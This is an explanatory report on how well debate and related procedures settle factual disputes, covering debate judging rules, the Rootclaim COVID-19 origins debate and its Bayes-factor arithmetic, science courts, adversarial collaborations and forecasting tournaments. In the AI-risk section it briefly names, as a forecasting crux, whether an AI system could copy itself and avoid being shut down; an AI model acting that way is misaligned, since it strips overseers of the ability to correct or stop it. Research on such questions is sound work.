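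Opponents usually answer a gallop by thoroughly refuting a few of its most important claims and asking listeners to distrust the rest. In the invented round, a sensible listener who had seen six of the twelve claims refuted would doubt the other six, though less strongly because the Negative had picked the easiest targets. A judge who must treat every unanswered claim as granted can't draw that conclusion, so the rule protects a galloping side from losing credibility. But a side with twelve good arguments will also leave its opponents short of time, so a judge can't identify a gallop by counting unanswered claims.

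### Judges who set aside what they know

Many policy debaters expect a judge to be *tabula rasa*, a blank slate, and to decide only on what the teams say. The main reason is fairness. A student assigned the socialist side of a motion shouldn't lose because the judge is a conservative, and teams can't prepare for a judge's private opinions. WUDC justifies having a judging manual on related grounds, saying that without shared norms, judges fall back on personal intuition and the habits of their local circuit.

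The rule clearly makes it harder to find out what is true. A structural engineer who is judging a debate, and knows that one side's figure for the strength of steel is wrong, has to ignore that knowledge. Few people defend the rule in its strictest form, and the main disagreement is over how much judges should intervene. *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* argues that anyone who would vote against the unsupported extinction claim has already accepted that judges should sometimes do so.

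WUDC's exception for wildly implausible claims covers extinction by water shortage, but it doesn't cover false claims that sound reasonable, which are the ones a lay judge most needs help with. Allowing judges to intervene more would catch more of these claims, but it would also let the judges' own mistakes and prejudices affect their decisions. Researchers face the same choice when they write instructions for the judges of AI debates.

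Judges have a lot of freedom even under the existing rules. According to *Gradual Disempowerment from AI in Competitive Debating*, a skilled judge in a close British Parliamentary round could plausibly justify a wide range of results. A well-argued explanation of a verdict is therefore weak evidence that another panel would have reached the same verdict.

### What switching sides teaches

The strongest defence of these rules is what they teach debaters. In *switch-side debating*, the same people argue for a motion in one round and against it in another, so they have to learn the best case for views they reject. Holden, a school debater, told the Californian public broadcaster KQED after a round that the "flip-flopping" was hard but a good skill to develop.

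Thau reports that arguing assigned sides led to more modest political views, because the advantages and disadvantages of a policy now came to mind at once. Thau also thinks that debaters learn to separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. Blatant misrepresentation is rare, in Thau's view, because opponents point it out and judges penalise it. But Thau leaves open whether debaters become more modest than the evidence warrants, and suggests testing the effect on humility.

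In the discussion of the 2021 championship, a former debater who had judged more rounds than they had debated gave a similar account. Debating taught them to restate an opponent's argument about as well as the opponent could, and to find the disagreement that the answer depended on. It also taught them to distrust their own conviction, after better debaters convinced them of a claim and others then convinced them just as thoroughly of its opposite. They doubted debating was the best way to learn any of this, and would have told most people to read about it instead.

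In *All of DL's Comments + Replies*, DL, one of the championship's organisers, told critics that debating varies enormously with how people teach and practise it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that the problems were more or less inherent to the format. He was confident that he and some friends could make solid progress on a complicated question in an hour's meeting, but thought an hour of competitive debate would probably leave them with worse beliefs about the topic than they started with.

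Neither side of that exchange had data, but the experiments by Schwardmann and colleagues partly support both. Habryka's prediction fits the finding that debaters' factual beliefs became less accurate once they had a side. The smaller bias among experienced debaters fits the claim that practice teaches caution about facts, though apparently not about the strength of one's own case. The former debater's lesson about conviction is also a problem for anyone who relies on verdicts. If skilled speakers can convince the same listener of a claim and then of its opposite, feeling convinced by a debate is poor evidence that the winner was right.

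### Ten thousand debates about data centres

The current American school season shows what many debates on one question can produce. In Public Forum, the resolution for September and October 2026 called for a federal moratorium on building "hyperscale" data centres, the largest computing sites, many of which run AI systems. The debate coach Stefan Bauschard (2026) reports in *100,000+ Students Are About to Spend the Year Arguing About AI* that about 80% of the coaches and 68% of the students who voted preferred this resolution to the alternative.

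The official list, NSDA's *Topics*, only partly supports Bauschard's claim that every major topic this season involves AI. One of two options for early 2027 in Lincoln-Douglas, a one-against-one format that focuses on values, is whether using AI in offensive military operations is immoral. But the year-long policy resolution is on national health insurance, which involves AI only if debaters bring it up.

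DebateUS's *Data Centers Scouting Report and File* (2026) covered a few local tournaments from the first weekends of debate on data centres. It gave its highest rating to the affirmative argument that utilities build power plants and lines for data centres and spread the cost over every household's bill. The argument was well supported, and DebateUS added that it wins because a lay judge understands it in one sentence. The best evidence about water, which concerned the limits of municipal supply on the hottest days of the year, was harder to explain, and hardly anyone was using it.

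Competition also exposed some bad evidence. Teams were predicting blackouts based on weak sources, including a solar marketing site, and opponents who read the sources' qualifications aloud won the point. DebateUS expected teams to replace that evidence within two weeks. Debaters who work on one resolution for months can correct errors in this way.

But many rounds depended on what the words of the resolution meant. It doesn't define "hyperscale", and the thresholds in use ranged from 20 megawatts to 5 gigawatts, a 250-fold range. Affirmative teams could avoid most arguments about lost jobs by choosing a very high threshold, and negative teams could bring in the whole cloud-computing industry by choosing a low one. The two sides also disagreed about whether a moratorium is a short pause. Affirmative teams usually said it was, but the Senate bill that most of them cited has no end date. In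 DebateUS's view, the structure of that bill decided more rounds than any evidence about harm did.

By late October, Bauschard had summarised the arguments from about 10,000 debates on the topic, using a scouting file of more than 2,100 pages. In *What High School Debaters Have Really Been Learning About AI*, Downes (2026) recommends the summary as a guide to what people consider important and where they disagree. A legislator voting on a moratorium could save weeks of research by reading it.

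Counting the verdicts would help much less. Suppose the affirmative had won 5,500 of the 10,000 rounds. Luck alone would almost never produce such a margin, so the affirmative side must have been easier to win. But the teams drew on many of the same sources and the judges applied similar rules, so the same persuasive mistake could have won thousands of rounds, and holding more rounds would not remove it.

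New evidence could remove it. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on certain state permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Researchers will be able to compare electricity bills there with bills in similar states, but the students who debated the moratorium this autumn had to argue about its effects without those figures.

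## Can a formal debate settle a factual dispute? The COVID-19 origins case

Two men who disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 each staked $100,000 on a debate about it. By February 2024 both judges had decided that the virus more likely came from animals than from a laboratory. The contest avoided several problems of tournament debating because the debaters believed what they argued and had hours to answer each other, and the judges were scientists who checked claims for themselves. But there is no agreed correct answer to check the verdict against, so the case mainly shows how people reached their views and whether the loser's complaints hold up.

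### The bet

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal for $169 million in 2008. He later founded Rootclaim, which estimates how likely disputed claims are by putting a number on each piece of evidence. Rootclaim offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. It modeled its offer on James Randi's promise of a million dollars to anyone who could demonstrate paranormal powers in a laboratory. A laboratory test can't settle where a pandemic began, so Rootclaim has the two sides argue before judges they both accept.

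Peter Miller, who describes himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, took the bet. The blogger Scott Alexander, who held the stakes for a $1,000 fee, describes it in *Practically-A-Book Review* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2024). The stake was a large part of Miller's savings, and he had never debated before. He thought a smart and unbiased judge would side with him about 80% of the time. The two judges would hear the same speeches, so a performance that misled one might well mislead the other. By that estimate, his chance of losing both votes was probably somewhere between 4%, if the judges made mistakes independently, and 20%, if they always made the same mistakes.

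The judges were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. They spent about 15 of those hours watching and moderating the debate, and the rest checking claims and writing their decisions.

The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides presented prepared arguments, then took questions from the judges and their opponent for about three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf in the genetics session.

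### Two coincidences

Each side could point to a striking coincidence. The pandemic began in Wuhan, home to a leading coronavirus laboratory. But the first five confirmed patients were all vendors at a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and half of the next 40 also had links to the market.

Deigin and Wilf relied heavily on the virus's *furin cleavage site*, a feature that helps it infect cells in the human airway. The site comes from twelve inserted genetic letters that the closest known bat viruses lack. Two years before the pandemic, the Wuhan laboratory and American colleagues had proposed adding such sites to bat viruses. Miller replied that the proposal was never funded and that, under its plan, the Americans would have done the engineering. He also argued that the laboratory had no virus close enough to start from, and that no engineer would have chosen such an odd version of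 the site.

Many exchanges concerned smaller claims that the judges could check. Wilf cited 92 patients who might have had COVID before the market outbreak. Miller correctly answered that World Health Organization investigators had reviewed and rejected all 92. But Alexander notes in a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, that the investigators could test only 67 of the patients, more than a year later, when antibodies might have faded.

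Miller also used the growth rate to argue against an early start. Cases doubled about every 3.5 days, which allows eight doublings in a month. If the virus had begun spreading a month earlier, there should have been 256 times as many cases by January. Wilf suggested that it might have spread more slowly at first. A judge can follow this exchange without training in virology, which is not true of most of the genetics.

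### Who changed their mind?

People could bet on who would win the debate on Manifold, a prediction market. The odds started at 70% for Rootclaim and moved towards Miller as the videos came out, although Alexander thinks that some of the later movement came from hints in the debaters' behaviour. A separate market on the origin of the virus moved much less, from about 70% to about 60% for a lab leak. Bettors may have thought that Miller was a great debater but wrong, or most people in that very large market may not have watched the debate.

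Alexander's estimate of the probability of a natural origin rose from about 50% to 90%. He thought he had learned more from watching 15 hours of debate than he would have from 15 hours of his own research. That is the right comparison, but it is one person's impression. Forecasters and scientists surveyed around the same time also leaned towards a natural origin.

Wilf did not change his mind. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had raised its estimated probability of a lab leak, and its challenge page now lists 94%. The tournament debaters whom Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed also kept most of their bias after hearing the other side.

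### How strong was the market evidence?

Rootclaim's method uses *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times more likely a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. You multiply your starting odds by this factor to get your new odds. Suppose you think two hypotheses are equally likely, then find evidence that is 20 times more likely under the first. The odds become 20 to 1 in favor of the first, a probability of about 95%. If you then find evidence that is 100 times more likely under the second, the odds become 20 to 100, and the probability of the first falls to about 17%.

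The biggest dispute was over the factor for the market outbreak. Miller argued that a natural pandemic would obviously start where people sold wild animals, whereas an infected laboratory worker could have started an outbreak anywhere. About 1 in 10,000 Wuhan residents was a vendor at the market, so he estimated the same chance that a leak would first appear there.

Wilf had two objections. First, he said an outbreak was more likely at the market than at a random place because the market was crowded, badly ventilated and full of cold, wet surfaces. He noted that several later outbreaks in China had also begun at seafood markets. Miller replied that infected imports had caused those outbreaks and that the virus had spread through the Wuhan market at its normal speed. Second, Wilf pointed out that 1 in 10,000 is only one of the two probabilities needed for a Bayes factor. The other is the chance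 that a natural pandemic would start at this market rather than at a restaurant, a farm or another market. Wilf put that chance below 3%. Alexander thought it was about 25%, and cited papers from 2004 and 2006 that had warned about viruses in such markets.

| Whose assumptions | Chance of a market outbreak after a leak | Chance if the origin was natural | Factor in favour of a natural origin |
|---|---|---|---|
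| Miller | 1 in 10,000 | Close to certain | About 10,000 |
| Alexander | 1 in 10,000 | About 25% | 2,500, which he reduced to 500 |
| Wilf | At least 1% | Under 3% | Under 3 |

Alexander made the final reduction, from 2,500 to 500, to allow for being wrong in some way he hadn't thought of. The choice of factor greatly affects the result. In the reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Wilf calculated that Alexander's estimate would become 94% for a lab leak if the market evidence were negligible.

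### The cost of modest numbers

Wilf also objected more generally that figures like 1 in 10,000 don't account for possible mistakes in the evidence or reasoning behind them. He gave the example of a prosecutor who says that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA at a crime scene. Laboratories mix up samples far more often than that, so the real chance of an innocent match is much higher. Similarly, suppose there is a 5% chance that Miller's reasoning about the market is badly wrong, and that if it is, a leak would have a 1 in 10 chance of first appearing there. The overall chance is then about 1 in 200, even if you are 95% sure that 1 in 10,000 is right.

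This correction can go too far. Alexander imagines a hundred things that could stop the sun from rising tomorrow, each extremely unlikely. Someone who modestly gave each a 1% chance would give the sun only about a 37% chance of rising.

Rootclaim adjusted its figures for possible error before presenting them. Wilf said he could have claimed a one-in-a-million chance that the furin cleavage site evolved naturally, but he used a factor of about 20 or 30. Miller's analysis gave the site a factor of 50 in favour of a leak, more than Wilf had asked for, so Wilf seemed to have conceded the point. Wilf complained in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024) that when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides, they settled on "some average of the two", which favoured whoever had given the more extreme numbers.

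Suppose each side has one piece of evidence, and each piece would have a factor of 10,000 if nobody allowed for error. The evidence cancels out if both sides report 10,000, or if both reduce their figure to 20 to allow for error. But if only one side reduces its figure, a judge who accepts both numbers ends up at 500 to 1 against the more careful side. Debaters therefore have a reason to exaggerate, just as they have a reason to speak faster when their opponents do. A judge could prevent this by asking each side whether its figure already allows for error.

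Wilf's complaint is weaker as an explanation of the verdict. He had himself mentioned odds of 700 million to one during the debate, to show where the evidence would lead without any allowance for human error. Miller responded with a slide that multiplied about twenty unlikely steps and got odds of more than 10²⁵ to one against a lab leak. Alexander first described the slide as partly a joke, then apologised in the follow-up and said it was entirely a joke.

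Taken seriously, the slide would be an example of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for breaking a claim into many steps and multiplying their probabilities until the claim looks impossible. A common mistake is treating related steps as independent. Suppose an engineer has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing an unusual cleavage site and a 1 in 20 chance of adding an odd extra piece, which multiply to 1 in 200. If the engineer chose the unusual site because they were deliberately testing such sites, they might add the extra piece half the time, and the chance of both would then be 1 in 20.

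Wilf also argued that very strong evidence on both sides should make people suspicious. If the virus came from animals, evidence that favours a leak by 10,000 to one should turn up by accident at most once in 10,000 cases, and vice versa. A mistake is more likely. Alexander lowered some of his own numbers as a result, but noted that a virus has many features, and anyone who examines fifty of them should expect to find about one 1-in-50 coincidence.

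### Six people, six answers

The debaters, the judges and two spectators, Alexander and Daniel Filan, all tried to calculate the odds. A reader of Astral Codex Ten listed the results as powers of ten, which convert to these odds:

| Person | Role | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf | Debater | 500 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Alexander | Spectator | 16 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Filan | Spectator | 25 to 1 for a natural origin |
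| Van Treuren | Judge | 320 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Stansifer | Judge | 1,300 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Miller | Debater | 500 billion billion to 1 for a natural origin |

The estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, but much of that range comes from Miller's joke. Alexander had also replaced Wilf's more extreme figures with adjusted ones at Wilf's request, and Miller never asked him to do the same. Alexander said the four neutral people's estimates differed by a factor of 50, though the listed figures differ by a factor of about 80. Either difference would matter on a closer question, since a factor of 16 is enough to turn 80% confidence in one answer into 80% confidence in the other.

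All four neutral people still favoured the same side. Their agreement is some evidence for the verdict, but they had all watched the same debate, which could have led them all to the same mistake.

Alexander suggested a better test of Rootclaim's method. Wilf could train five people to use it and have them analyse difficult questions independently. If their answers agreed, that would at least show that the method doesn't depend on who uses it, though all five could still be wrong. Wilf doubted that such a test would convince many people, but said he had no better idea.

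### Did the better debater win?

Wilf thought Miller's skill might have counted for more than the evidence. Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study, and often had slides ready for the exact objection just raised. In his closing argument, Wilf said Miller probably knew more about COVID-19's origins than anyone in the world. He thought Miller had won the arguments over details, but that the overall picture still favoured a leak.

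Alexander gives an example of how that can happen. One debater says it makes no sense for aliens to cross space, circle a few fields in Kansas and leave. The opponent produces a witness and proves that he was sober. The first debater can't explain the sighting, but doesn't need to. Alexander thought Wilf's problem was different, because Wilf never clearly explained his overall picture. Both sides relied on the same kinds of evidence, and Wilf's held up worse under questioning.

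Much of Miller's advantage also came from knowing the subject, which is a good reason to win a debate about facts. The judges had about 85 hours outside the sessions to check his claims, and they explained their decisions in roughly 30,000 and 10,000 words. His fluency may still have influenced them, but they had a much better chance of noticing a false claim than a tournament judge does.

Wilf's other explanation was that the judges made mistakes in their calculations. But both judges said that the calculations were secondary. Stansifer doubted that this kind of calculation was appropriate, and did one only because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren reasoned intuitively and also did the calculation, and was relieved when the results agreed. The judges also can't have simply averaged the two sides' totals, because the midpoint between Wilf's and Miller's, in powers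 of ten, is about a billion to one for a natural origin, far more extreme than either judge's figure.

But judges who rely on intuition can still make the error Wilf had in mind. A judge who feels that the market outbreak would be an amazing coincidence after a leak may be overestimating the evidence just as much as one who writes down 10,000. The judges' statements show that correcting the arithmetic might not have changed their minds, but their intuitions could still have been wrong.

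Rootclaim now blames "mistakes we made in structuring the debate" and has changed the format. The debate takes place mostly in a shared document over about a month. The debaters take turns writing for 48 hours, and the judges then have 24 hours to comment, so a debater can find out early that a judge has misunderstood something. To stop anyone from flooding the document, each turn has a word limit 30% lower than the last. If the first limit is 10,000 words, a debater can write at most about 33,000 in total. A live debate follows, limited to material from the document.

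Written exchanges reduce the advantage of a quick memory, and the shrinking limit makes a Gish gallop harder. Alexander found the changes reasonable but didn't think they would have altered the result. The new rule that judges must rely on the opponent to check sources, and must not check them themselves, looks like a step backwards. Independent checking made the first verdict more credible, and without it the judges will miss any false citation that the opponent misses.

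### When is such a debate worth having?

Alexander said he would probably change his mind in response to another Rootclaim debate with participants as good as these, but not to just any cash challenge. He thought the debate had worked mainly because the judges were very capable scientists with relevant expertise. The stakes had to be high enough that neither side minded paying for such judges. Many intelligent people also had to be undecided on the question. Competent judges would already have an answer to whether the Earth is flat, and anyone truly undecided would be a strange person to trust. Alexander thought even COVID vaccines would be a difficult subject for this reason.

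Rootclaim makes a stronger claim for cash challenges, arguing that when one side will risk money and the other won't, onlookers can tell which is more confident and therefore more likely to be right. But willingness to bet also depends on wealth. A $100,000 stake was a small part of Wilf's fortune and a large part of Miller's savings. The person who offers a challenge may also refuse to pay. The Institute for Historical Review, a Holocaust-denial group, offered $50,000 for proof that the Holocaust happened. When an Auschwitz survivor submitted his testimony, the group rejected it, and he had to sue to get the money.

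Some scientists turn down such offers on principle. Steve Kirsch, an entrepreneur who spreads the false claim that COVID vaccines have killed more people than they have saved, offered the vaccine scientist Paul Offit $1 million for a debate. Offit refused, explaining in *RFK, Jr.’s cronies offered global vaccine expert Dr. Paul Offit $1 million* (2025) that only the strength and reproducibility of the evidence would matter, not what either man said on stage.

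David Gorski, writing in Science-Based Medicine (2026), adds that sharing a stage with a scientist makes a baseless view look like one side of a real scientific dispute, and that a scientist who isn't ready for a Gish gallop may do badly. Kirsch had cited a 2019 paper by Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch as proof that scientists should accept debates. Gorski points out that the paper is about how to answer science deniers in public and warns that a poor performance can help the denier. He has softened his position a little, partly because the doctor and YouTuber Mikhail Varshavski did well in a filmed debate with 20 supporters of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. Gorski still thinks these debates are usually a bad idea, but doubts that scientists can avoid them altogether.

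Alexander replied to the worry about legitimacy by pointing out that about 66% of Americans already believed the lab-leak theory, compared with 16% who believed in a natural origin. Refusing to debate had not kept the theory obscure. He also thought that a rule against accepting challenges would give them too much importance, because it would imply that losing one proves something. He argued that people should instead say openly that a challenge proves nothing beyond the arguments made in it. His point about public opinion is a good reason to debate a theory that most people already believe, but it does much less to justify debating a claim that few people have heard.

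The verdict did not end the dispute about COVID's origin. In *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, the physicist Weissman (2026) challenges an influential 2022 study that placed the first human infections at the market. The subject also remains political. At a Republican-led Senate hearing in July 2026 on the pandemic and its origins, the former government scientist Anthony Fauci declined to answer questions more than 100 times, according to Techdirt.

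Wilf has since debated Kirsch, this time defending the mainstream view that COVID vaccines saved more lives than they took. The two had spent about a year trying to agree on judges. In *The $3.3M debate*, Kirsch (2025) reported on November 25, 2025 that they were arguing over Czech health records and that the judges had not yet decided. He also wrote that Wilf could still win by confusing the judges, which gave Kirsch a way to explain a loss before the decision was made.

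## Which other procedures are used for disputed factual questions?

Scientists and governments have proposed several procedures that keep some features of debate and change others. A science court keeps the advocates, but its judges rule only on questions of fact. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design an experiment together instead of making speeches. Forecasting tournaments have no opposing sides and reward people for giving accurate probabilities.

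### A court for scientific facts

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later called the science court. He wanted better advice on decisions that mix unsettled science with politics, and he distrusted the usual expert committees because their members often had fixed opinions and little public accountability. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes his three rules: separate the scientific question from the moral and political ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the findings. In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination.

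Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had independently proposed nearly the same thing, explains in *The Science Court* (1993) that the judges might decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but not whether that many cancers was acceptable in return for electricity. The judges would be scientists, but not necessarily specialists in the disputed field, because specialists would probably have taken a side already.

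President Ford's administration set up a task force in 1976, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member. Under its plan, the advocates would first list the relevant facts that both sides accepted. The court would then hear arguments about the disputed claims and publish a finding on each, or state that there wasn't enough evidence for one. By January 1977, 28 scientific organisations supported testing the idea.

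The trial never took place. Jimmy Carter became president that month, and his administration had other priorities. The best remaining chance was in Minnesota, where the governor suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but they never agreed to take part, and by spring 1978 the attempt had failed.

A science court needs both sides to take part, but one side usually has a reason to refuse. Kantrowitz and Mazur later ran small, informal versions at universities. According to Mazur, the side that was losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side needed prodding. A company that already has a permit for its power line gains nothing if the court finds the line safe, and could lose a great deal if the court finds it unsafe. Rootclaim gave its opponent a reason to take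 part by offering the chance to win $100,000.

Critics also doubted that anyone could separate facts from values. Mazur replies that the university trials never had serious trouble doing so. People could always ask whether chemicals leaking from a dump at Love Canal, in New York State, had made residents ill without asking what the government should do for them. But somebody still has to choose the questions, and a court that considers only whether a power line causes cancer may answer correctly and ignore what matters most to the people who live beside it. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who wants to revive the science court, rejects Kantrowitz's strict division between facts and values for a related reason. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she argues that people can't debate the science separately from how they will use it.

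Mazur came to think that the judges were unnecessary. In the power-line case, the scientists on the two sides had argued for three years with almost no direct contact. He asked the two who believed the line was dangerous to list their factual claims, then sent the list to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable but found a revised list much better. Across the trials, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected, and nobody could resolve the remaining disagreements, usually for lack of data. Mazur concluded that a referee who helped the two sides write down where they agreed and disagreed would be enough.

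This is thin evidence, since there were only a few trials, their organisers had proposed the idea, and Mazur stopped the power-line exercise before anyone had argued before a judge. But it points to a weakness of ordinary debate. A tournament judge has to name a winner even when nobody knows the answer yet. A judge who can give odds, as the judges in the COVID-19 debate did, can express that uncertainty.

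### Agreeing on the test first

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a study together, agree on what each theory predicts, and publish the results jointly. They do much of their arguing before anyone knows the results, when each side has a reason to reject a test that favours the other but neither can choose its methods to suit the data.

Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, used this method on an old dispute in political psychology. Some researchers think conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals do, others think the two groups are about equal, and a third camp thinks that extremists on both sides are the rigid ones. The team included people who had published work in support of each view, and it proceeded in five steps:

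1. **Choose a measure.** The adversaries listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity. Each of them rated every measure independently, and then they met to discuss the ratings. Only one measure was acceptable to everyone: how far people change a belief when they see evidence against it or for an alternative.
2. **Remove bias from the materials.** They tested 26 pairs of opposing political statements on 2,012 people. One pair said that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. They kept only pairs that all the adversaries considered fair.
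3. **Register the plan.** They recorded their hypotheses and methods before running the main studies.
4. **Give the data to someone neutral.** A moderator who had not helped to design the study did all the analysis.
5. **Interpret and publish together.**

The two main studies had 6,181 participants. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. Extremism had a similarly small effect. The paper concludes that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and this kind of rigidity are probably unwarranted.

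However, the adversaries had deliberately left open how large an effect would have to be to matter. A researcher who expected conservatives to be more rigid can point to the direction of the result, and one who expected no difference can point to its size. A debate judge would have had to choose between them based on what the judge thought "more rigid" meant.

### What the opponents believed afterwards

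*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a narrower dispute that ended with more agreement. When people look at a display of faces, they overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when that group is also a minority where they live.

Language models extracted the competing claims, identified the main points of disagreement and suggested experiments, which the researchers then refined. Two experiments varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. The extra overestimation did occur, and the two camps' levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together after they saw the results. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI helped.

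The best-known recent collaboration tested two theories of consciousness and ended without a verdict. *Global neuronal workspace theory* holds that information becomes conscious when a network involving the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. *Integrated information theory* holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Supporters of both theories had agreed on what would count as passing or failing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

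Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Researchers found only the first. Their equipment was probably sensitive enough to detect the second, because it picked up similar responses elsewhere in the brain. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. They did not, but this result is less clear because few of the patients' implanted electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas.

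Both theories passed some of the other tests, and the neutral researchers invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Each theory's supporters added their own interpretation. The researchers had acknowledged in the paper that a theorist can keep a theory by changing its claim about where in the brain consciousness arises and leaving its mathematical core alone. Workspace supporters have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, is one of the researchers behind a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice, which Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

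Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who championed adversarial collaboration, had warned the team not to expect the results to change anyone's mind, even if they clearly favoured one theory.

A survey of researchers who had taken part in such projects mostly supports him. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) received replies from 29 researchers across 13 projects. Ten reported that beliefs had shifted, seven reported no change, and twelve gave more complicated answers. Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. Researchers whose side did well may have been more willing to reply, but it is unlikely that almost none of the 29 were on the losing side.

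Most of the 29 respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, but 27 would do it again, and nobody thought the result was worse than their usual research. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so these are only the opinions of people who finished. One arbiter of several projects thought the small changes of mind were reasonable, because the results tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

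### Scoring people for accuracy

In a forecasting tournament, participants give a probability for each of several events and receive a score once the outcomes are known. With a suitable scoring rule, such as the one Schwardmann and colleagues used for their prizes, people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who hears a good objection therefore gains by revising their forecast at once, unlike a debater, who does not gain by conceding the point.

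In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The participants were experts on particular threats and *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. FRI gave participants a reason to engage with each other's arguments, and it found large disagreements between the two groups.

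Scoring works badly for the main question because nobody will be left to collect a prize if humanity dies out, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would put the probability at zero. FRI can score only the nearer and less dramatic predictions. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to results on AI tests that then happened. Under the prize rule in the debating study, someone who forecast 9.7% for something that happened would have an 18% chance of winning the prize, while someone who answered 50% without thinking would have a 75% chance.

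### Eight weeks of disagreement about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then tried to find out why people disagree so much about AI in particular. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project with 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants. The concerned participants were all experts whom FRI found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, both groups read, wrote and talked to each other by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

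| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI more capable than people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

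The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, since FRI found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader pointed out, though, that the sceptics' summary left out the first item on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

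Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair, or 1.2 points.

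Part of the reason is arithmetic. Your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely you think each answer is. If a sceptic at 0.12% sees a 10% chance that METR will report such a finding, they can't consistently expect it to raise their probability above 1.2%, even if they would drop to zero without it. To jump to 20%, they would have to think the finding had at most a 0.6% chance of happening. People this far apart are therefore unlikely to find one near-term question that they expect to bring their estimates close together.

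Most of the project's questions will have answers by 2030, which will show whose short-term forecasts were better. The September 2025 results suggest that the superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress, but they don't settle the larger dispute. The sceptics in the 2023 project already thought that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed with the concerned group about what would happen after that. FRI leaves open how much accurate forecasts for 2030 should count as evidence about 2100.

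### Choosing a procedure

| Procedure | Who chooses the side? | What does conceding cost? | Will the answer be known? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament debate | A draw or a rule | Usually the round | Rarely | About an hour, plus preparation |
| Science court | Advocates argue their own view | Ground in a political fight | Only if the data exist | Unknown, as no full trial took place |
| Adversarial collaboration | Researchers defend their own view | Some reputation | Often in part, when the data come in | High; usually more work than an ordinary study |
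| Forecasting tournament | Nobody has a side | Nothing, and an accurate change improves the score | Yes, on a set date, for questions that can be scored | Low per question, but the wait may be long |
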